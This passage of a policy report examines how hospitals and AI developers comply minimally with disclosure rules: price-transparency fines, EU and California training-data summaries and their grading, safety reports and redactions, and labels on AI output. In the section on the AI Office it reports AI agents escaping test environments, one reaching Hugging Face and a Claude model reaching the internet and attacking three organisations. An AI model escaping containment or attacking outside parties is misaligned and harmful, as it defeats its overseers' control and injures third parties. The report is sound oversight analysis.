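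Large hospitals were even less likely to be fined. Of the ten hospitals that CMS fined in 2025, the biggest had 140 beds, according to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Hospital Price Transparency Fine Enforcement in 2025*. Nine of the first 27 hospitals fined had 30 beds or fewer. Yet hospitals with at least 300 beds, which make up only 14% of hospitals, accounted for 31% of enforcement actions up to 2023. They presumably had the staff to correct their files before CMS fined them. Some hospitals have said they would rather pay the fine than comply, according to a Modern Healthcare report that the insurers' lobby AHIP quotes in *ICYMI* (2024).

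In the formula, a fine is a random event, but CMS warns hospitals by letter before fining them. Only 14 of the 1,287 cases it opened between 2021 and 2023 had led to a fine by May 2024. A hospital now faces an almost certain fine if it ignores every letter, but it risks little by waiting for the first one. The cheapest course is therefore to withhold prices until a letter comes and then publish them.

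The fine's starting date makes waiting even cheaper. Holy Cross Hospital contested a penalty of $4,230 a day for 77 days, or $325,710 in total (HHS Departmental Appeals Board, *Holy Cross Hospital, DAB CR6830*, 2026). The penalty began on 21 June 2023, almost two and a half years after the duty took effect. At the same daily rate, a full year would have cost about $1.54 million. If fines ran from the first day of a breach, hospitals would also pay for the time they spent waiting for a letter.

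A regulator can also increase a hospital's chance of receiving a letter. CMS sent 519 letters over about two months in spring 2026, reaching about 9% of all hospitals. The template should make the checks behind these letters easier because software can read every file. But fines have not increased with the letters, as PRA still counted 28 in September 2026, the same number as on CMS's list in March.

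The 2026 amendments cut a fine by 35% if the hospital gives up its right to a hearing, which would reduce the large hospital's maximum to about $1.3 million. CMS had reason to want fewer disputes, since eight of the first 14 hospitals fined had appealed by March 2024. It refuses the discount to hospitals that post no file or no prices for patients. Hospitals that post an incomplete file can still get the discount, which makes malicious compliance cheaper than open refusal. A drafter could offer the reduction only to firms that also correct the fault by a set date.

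## Summaries of AI training data

Hospitals in the United States published price files for three and a half years before they had to follow a standard template. AI developers in the EU had a template from the start, though the European Commission released it only nine days before their duty to summarize training data began on 2 August 2025. California imposed a similar duty in January 2026 without a template. Many developers fall under both laws, so comparing their disclosures under each shows how much a fixed format and a fine add to a similar requirement.

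### California's loose list

The "high-level summary" under AB 2013 must cover the sources of the data, any copyrighted or personal material, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and any synthetic (AI-generated) data. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives "web, books, video" as examples of sources. A developer that described its sources in only that much detail could plausibly argue that it had complied.

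The law also sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to sue under its general law on unfair business practices and show that a vague summary is an unfair practice.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged even this light duty as unconstitutional. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked for an injunction to block the law during the case, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments' protections of property and due process. The judge accepted that xAI had standing to sue because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But to win on the property claim, xAI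 had to show that the information was a trade secret. The judge found that it had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, and denied the injunction on 5 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

That ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). In May, xAI told the appeal court that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued in a brief supporting the law that such disclosures help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

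xAI has meanwhile published summaries for two Grok models under the more detailed European template. That makes it harder to argue that a high-level summary gives away trade secrets, though xAI could reply that it kept the European ones vague for exactly that reason. A drafter in the United States faces an awkward trade-off here. The less a law demands, the easier it is to defend against a claim like xAI's, and the easier it is for a firm to satisfy without telling anyone much.

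### The European template and its list of websites

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. As with the rules on disclosing hospital prices, deterrence also depends on how likely a fine is.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three sections.

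1. *General information.* The provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the date of release in the EU. It describes the text, images, audio and video used in training, and ticks a size range for each. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), a span of 10,000 times.
2. *Data sources.* The provider describes public datasets, private datasets from third parties, data it crawled from the web, data from its own users, synthetic data and anything else.
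3. *Data processing.* The provider explains how it respected copyright holders who had opted out of data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

How much detail the provider must give depends on where the data came from. For content licensed from rightsholders, the provider only has to tick "yes" and select the kinds of content, because the rightsholders signed the contract and already know about the use. For public datasets, it must name and link to every large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind.

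The most detailed requirements cover web crawling. A provider must name its crawlers, explain how they behave, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small firm may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Because these lists can be long (a developer that scraped 10 million domains would have to list a million), the Commission lets providers supply them as downloadable files.

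A publisher in the other 90% would learn nothing from such a list. The Commission recommends that providers answer individual queries about unlisted sites, but does not require it. The duty to list domains also excludes collections compiled by others, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A developer can therefore train on the same pages without listing any domains, as long as it names the archive. The exclusion is reasonable only if the developer says which version it used, because anyone can then inspect it. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version.

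*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, argues that the broad ranges leave too much room for ambiguity. The wording is also inconsistent: the field calls for a list of domain names, but the accompanying notice twice describes the same information as a summary in "summarised narrative form". A provider could cite that phrase to justify describing its sources in a sentence. That argument should fail because the field's instruction is specific, but the Commission could have prevented it by deleting the phrase.

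The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and order corrections. It will not check whether a provider used a particular book or article.

### How the summaries are graded

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down into 242 checks. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade, meaning whether somebody could act on the information.

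For each metric, a grader gives 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. If three metrics have weights of 3, 1 and 1, a summary that scores 0 on the first and 1 on the others earns 2 of 5 points, or 40%. Without weights, it would earn 67%. The graders leave out fields that don't apply, convert the totals to percentages and assign letter grades from A+ to F.

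Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory, to reward firms that volunteer more, so a low grade doesn't mean that a summary breaks the law. The graders can't see the training data, so a good "correctness" grade doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed the facts. Many of their remarks under that heading concern matters such as date formats. One person graded each summary and another verified the result, which is a weaker check than two independent gradings. Mozilla, which campaigns for more openness about AI, funded the work. The team had not yet tested its idea of usefulness on the rightsholders the summaries are meant for. The grades are still the best available comparison, because the team published every metric and anyone can redo the scoring.

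### One strong summary and one weak one

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, an open model whose developers publish its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is typical of summaries from large developers. In the table, "opt-outs" are mostly robots.txt files, in which site owners list what crawlers should not access.

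| Field | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | 18 named, with links | Text from Common Crawl, with no edition or link |
| Licensed content | No | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", a box OpenAI added |
| Crawlers | Ticked "yes", then left blank | GPTBot, with its purpose, behaviour and rough dates |
| Domains crawled | Blank | Kinds of website, without one domain name |
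| Data from users | No | "No" for the model, "yes" for other products |
| Synthetic data | Ticked "yes", then left blank | GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models |
| Opt-outs | Honoured, and applied to older crawls back to 2013 | GPTBot designed to obey them |
| Illegal content | Software that removes toxic documents, with a link to its training data | Measures that "may include" various filters |

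OpenAI's answer on domains lists "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". A newspaper can't tell from this whether OpenAI crawled its site.

OpenAI's answer on public datasets is odd under the 3% rule. It ticked text, images, audio and video, but named a dataset only for text. If no image dataset exceeded 3% of the public images, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public image datasets, and the same applies to audio and video. That is possible, but the AI Office could settle it with one question. An assessor can do this arithmetic for any summary in a minute.

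The entry on user data may be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with "the AI model". It ticked "yes" for its other products, and explained that it may use conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to train models including GPT-5.5. The first answer makes sense if read literally, since nobody could have talked to GPT-5.5 before it existed. But a user who read only that answer would get the wrong idea about whether OpenAI trains on conversations. The Commission is partly to blame, because it should have asked about conversations with any of the provider's models.

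A provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the EU on 23 April 2026, but the version of the summary examined in AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) was dated 26 June. The version described here is dated 29 July. It is still labelled "v1" and has no link to the earlier version, although the template calls for links to previous versions.

The lab gave OpenAI's June version a C+ for transparency (68%) and a D+ for usefulness (48%). The part on crawling scored 73% for transparency and 24% for usefulness. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) shows that the Apertus 1.5 summary first got 2% and 0% for the same part, even though neither summary named a domain. OpenAI deserved the higher mark, because a site owner who knows the name GPTBot can block it. But 73% is generous for a summary that left out the domain names, which rightsholders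 need most, and anyone who uses these grades should look at usefulness first.

The blank crawling fields lowered Apertus 1.5's grades to a C and a C+ in August. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) had given the previous version an A and an A+, with minor complaints such as a missing list of EU languages. The Swiss team may have ticked the wrong box, since all 18 datasets it named belong under a different heading. By December the lab had raised the grades to B+ and A+. It has also given the team full marks throughout for synthetic data, although the summary's only entry there is "yes". With errors of this size, the grades can distinguish an A from a D, but hardly a C from a C+.

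### From five summaries to eighty

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, developers' legal pages and model repositories and found only four labelled summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a file titled "Data Summary" that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, because its structure resembled the template, and gave it a D and an F. In the file, Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

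The lab has kept counting since. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, its live tracker, gives the figures for early December.

| | January 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 5 | 39 | 80 |
| Summaries graded | 5 | 38 | 64 |
| Models judged to lack one | Not counted | 20 | 46 |
| Share of these models with a summary | – | 66% | 63% |

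The AI Office could enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect. The extra year let developers prepare, but most of the large ones treated the enforcement date as their deadline and published only as it approached. Some of them might have published in 2026 anyway, but the start of enforcement explains the timing much better than anything else does. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that firms were exploiting the grace period.

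The number of summaries has doubled since August, but the share of models that have one has fallen slightly, because developers release models about as fast as they document them. Both figures are rough. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, and several of those cover models from 2023, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. Summaries for models released before 2 August 2025 are not due until 2 August 2027, so Microsoft is early with these, and the total makes other developers look more compliant than they are.

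The true number of missing summaries could be lower or higher than the 46 listed. Google accounts for 14 of them and Anthropic for six. Google publishes one document for a whole "family" of models, and may believe that it covers some of the 14. OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the lab accepts could be lawful if Sol is only a modified Luna. But the tracker has no entry, published or missing, for Moonshot or Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, so the true number is probably higher. Even Bria AI, a small firm with excellent grades for two models, is listed as missing a summary for a third.

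The grades have moved much less than the count. Of the 64 summaries graded by early December:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or lower | 3 | 27 |

In August the AI Accountability Lab described the typical summary as a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness, and that is still roughly true. Large developers don't seem to improve with practice. The lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra the same scores in every section of the template, so the company probably reuses the same text. Anthropic's scores rose only from 57% and 48% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 60% and 49% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

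The average quality of summaries has fallen since January because the mix of developers changed, not because enforcement made summaries worse. The early ones came from small developers who care about openness, and the later ones from companies that had previously published none. A summary graded C is better than no summary. But a deadline mainly threatens firms that have no summary, because that breach is obvious. A firm with a poor summary can expect a letter and time to correct it, so the 2 August deadline gave it little reason to write a good one.

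The lab also struggled to find the documents, although providers must publish them visibly on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model. The lab says it found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's by chance, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central portal with an online form. The Commission already runs the Transparency Database, and a similar portal for these documents could automatically reject blank fields.

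### Why small developers score higher

Every summary that got an A for transparency came from a small developer or a publicly funded project. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI mostly got Cs for transparency and Cs or Ds for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded laboratories should certainly be able to do what small teams can. Section 1 lists that comparison among the signs of malicious compliance, but it should be read with some caution because the small teams had an easier task.

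Five of the six summaries with an A or A+ for transparency have no score for the usefulness of their crawling information, because the graders found nothing to assess. These developers mostly trained on datasets that others had compiled and published, so they had no list of domains to reveal or keep from competitors, and less reason to fear a lawsuit. A large developer has a motive to withhold its list that is unrelated to cost, because every publisher considering a claim would want to see it.

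A fairer test compares only the developers that had crawling to report. The lab scored 51 summaries on the usefulness of that section. Four got 100%, and 44 got 39% or less. Two of the four came from small or public developers (Pleias and the Apertus team), and the other two came from Nvidia, for its Nemotron 3 models, and Adobe, for its image generator Firefly. Nvidia and Adobe both have many competitors and lawyers. Their positions differ somewhat from those of OpenAI or Google, because Nvidia publishes much of its training data and Adobe relies heavily on licensed images. Their scores still show that a large company can fill in this section in a way outsiders can use.

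Some omissions can be judged without a comparison. A developer knows which edition of Common Crawl it used and could easily name it while revealing little to a competitor. Mistral still hadn't named its crawler in August, so site owners could not block it. The trade secret argument is weak for details like these. It is strongest for the domain list, and the Commission had already considered it when it limited the list to a tenth of the domains.

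### What the developers and the AI Office have said

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told reporters in January that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. That answer would have been fair nine days after the template appeared, but it was less so after five months, when four much smaller teams had managed to produce summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues also wrote to those four teams, but only the Apertus team replied before the paper was finished. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account.

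Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The lab's tracker, citing press reports, adds that the Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. These requests can cover information that the public summary omits, such as the full list of domains. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so vagueness is riskier for a firm in its answers to the Office than in its public summary. If the Office published an early decision on one field, as CNIL did on the refusal button, the whole industry would know whether "region-specific portals" counts as a domain name.

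### Three gaps between disclosure and protection

Better summaries would still leave some of the law's aims out of reach. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in laws on data transparency.

*Specification.* The required disclosure doesn't match the goal. Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation, which describes the data, from access, which lets outsiders find out whether a particular work is in the dataset, or examine a sample or the whole dataset. Laws like AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) require documentation. The Commission's stated aim is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, but an author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel needs an answer about that novel.

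Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the national court put questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In November, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the questions about training were inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A list of domains might have given the publisher a starting point, if its site was large enough to appear. Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' queries, but the template doesn't require providers to report material that a model only looks up while answering.

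*Enforcement.* Somebody has to check that a disclosure is true. Shen and colleagues compare training data rules with nutrition labels, which regulators also struggle to police. But a laboratory can test food, while outsiders can rarely tell from a model what data it was trained on. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a passage doesn't prove much about whether the model was trained on it. Extracting a passage doesn't prove much about its source either, because the developer may have got the same article from the publisher's website, Common Crawl or a blog.

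Shen and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a developer used the data it disclosed and testing whether it left something out. For the first, researchers can compare the probability the model assigns to the disclosed texts with the probability it assigns to similar texts from outside the training set. The second test is the one that matters for malicious compliance, but it requires researchers to already suspect what is missing. Some facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned, so a regulator will usually learn of a false statement about them only if a worker, supplier or consumer complains.

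Website owners can check a developer's list of domains against their own server logs, which record visits by named crawlers. A visit doesn't prove that the developer trained on the page, and a small site may lawfully be absent from the list. But if GPTBot had copied most of a very large site and OpenAI's list omitted it, the owner would have good grounds to complain. Owners can't make this check as long as developers disclose only kinds of website.

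Court records offer another way to check the summaries. The lab noted in August that none of the data sources disputed in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries. Reddit, for instance, accused Anthropic in 2025 of scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries gave no information about the domains it had scraped. Allegations aren't evidence, but the AI Office can use them to decide what to ask.

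Even an accurate disclosure may have no effect if nobody uses it or if developers don't change what they do. Shen and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that most people neither understand nor use the mass of information that disclosure laws produce. Training data summaries have a better chance than most disclosures of having an effect, because their likely readers are publishers, collecting societies and data protection authorities that have their own lawyers. Those readers need the names of domains, datasets and crawlers, but current summaries mostly give them descriptions.

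## AI safety documents and labels on AI output

A website owner can check a developer's list of crawled domains against the site's own server logs. Outsiders have no similar way to check a safety claim, such as the claim that a model can't help somebody make a biological weapon, because the evidence is in internal tests that only the developer's staff and the evaluators it approves can see. Labels on AI output are much easier to check, since anyone can generate an image, post it and look for the label.

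### What developers must publish about safety

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it. In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's duty on severe risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but Mätzler notes that the AI Office expects providers that don't sign to comply in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

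| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage severe risks |
| For the authorities only | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Incident reports | Full framework and model reports |
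| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A document's date is the easiest thing to check. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety report. California's SB 53 now requires the report by the time of release, so anyone can spot a late one by comparing two dates.

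The content is harder to judge because SB 53 lets each developer define the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. A developer breaks the law mainly by departing from its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The group said that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend), and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

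OpenAI's explanation may be true, but a safety framework does little to constrain a firm that can reinterpret it after a release. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. Nobody could have shown that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little. YouTube's DSA auditor likewise faulted the company for missing its own four-day target.

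### What Anthropic published and what METR read

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that its best tests of whether models can automate research had "saturated", meaning models now score too high for the results to tell them apart. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of screening software. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

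METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, compared part of the public text with a private version. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

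Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. But readers could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97, which matters for judging how soon the company will cross a threshold. A rule could require developers to publish the estimate and its range, not only whether it is above or below a threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing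 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous report, from February, because its argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI automates research completely. Anthropic discussed partial speed-up in its August report, so outside review probably improved it, but the report left out the most informative number.

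### Redactions and the terms of access

On the same day, METR published a broader study based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

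Readers can check little of this. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the passages because they were confidential and could help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

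The company's reason is credible, since other laboratories could learn from an account of how one doubled its pace. People who want AI development to slow down should also hesitate to see it published. But a firm hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and outsiders can't check it against the missing passages. SB 53 partly solves this problem for the documents it covers. A developer that redacts one must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, during which a state investigator could read it.

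METR's agreements with Anthropic gave the company different powers over each publication.

| METR publication, 2026 | What METR examined | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version |
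| 20 October, misalignment section of the August report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, and made no redactions |
| 5 November, speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had and whether findings depended on it |

The first row comes from METR (2026), and the second from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, whose reviewers had read only Anthropic's report, but it cut a great deal from the November study, whose researchers had seen far more. Some trade-off between access and redaction is probably unavoidable. The November terms are the better model for a drafter, because readers at least learn where evidence is missing.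 METR's study includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Governments can lose access too. In September the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, reportedly lost the chance to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted US authorities to review the models first. A law that relies on outside evaluators should therefore give them a right of access.

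### The AI Office's questions and unreleased models

The AI Office can demand information that the public can't see. In August it sent its first formal requests to some providers of the most advanced models, asking how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a firm doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which may matter more for safety claims than for any other disclosure in the Act, because employees see the test results.

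Other requests concern incidents from the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, which it judged insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

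It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that treating an escape during testing as putting an agent into service was "a bit of a stretch". A Commission official answered that the Office won't police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions.

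Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The Commission's reading would also leave developers unsure whether the duties applied until something had gone wrong, which is a poor way to make them prepare. But under Scannell's reading, the riskiest period may fall outside the Act, because companies use their strongest models internally before release and sometimes never release them. SB 53 covers part of that period by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency office. According to Huxiu, SB 53's main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, whereas an Illinois law names development as a trigger.

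As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had made no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to the summary in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a theory that a court may eventually have to test. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify matters such as computing use and test results.

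### The audits promised to the White House

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

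These dates are in the wrong order because each company will choose its auditor a month before anyone has to settle what the auditor should measure. The first contracts may well use the company's own criteria, and EY's audit of Facebook shows the risk of that. Letting companies choose their auditors also creates the conflict of interest described earlier. One advantage of this order is that auditors already at work could tell the government which standards they can test. An assessor should ask whether each contract lets the auditor examine unreleased models, and whether the auditor may publish a negative finding or say that the company has redacted one.

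### What the labelling rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Firms and public bodies that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose their use of AI. Firms and public bodies that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people concerned.

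Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. A firm that doesn't follow it should be able to explain how its own method complies.

A machine-readable mark can be metadata, which is information attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound. Metadata can include details such as the tool and the date, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and some software drops it when recompressing a file. A good watermark survives more handling but usually carries less information, and reading it may require the developer's software.

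| | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 942 as amended | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | In the metadata of generated files |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text | An option that the provider must offer users | On most generated content |
| Platforms' duty | None | From 2027, show provenance data and don't knowingly strip it | Check uploads for marks and label the posts |

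California also requires large providers to offer a free tool that tells people whether the provider's own system made or altered a file. The tool is useful because testers can check a file without special access. China requires the most of platforms. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform must say so. If only the uploader declares it, the platform must label it as possibly AI-made. If the platform detects only traces of generation, it must label the file as suspected AI-made.

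EU law doesn't ensure that marks on AI output reach the viewer. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark the output but doesn't require platforms to keep the mark. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes only as one of the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

### Testing labels and chatbots

Tests from before these duties began suggest that the weak point is real. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with embedded provenance data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in the description, where few would see it. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that several large platforms had labelled about 30% of the more than 500 AI-made posts it had published on them. Google and Meta missed some content made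 with their own tools, which is harder to excuse because they run both the generator and the platform and can't blame another company's format.

One video is a small test, and platforms may have improved since, but the tests are easy to repeat. Suppose a generator marks 95% of its images, 60% of the marks survive the upload, and the platform shows a label on half of the images whose marks survive. A viewer sees a label on 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 28.5% of the images. The developer can truthfully report 95%, and the platform can blame the lost marks on its compression software. To measure each step separately and find out who is responsible, a tester can post a few hundred images, download them again and run them through the provider's detection tool before looking for labels. The sample should also include some unaltered photographs, since a platform that labels everything would otherwise get a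 perfect score.

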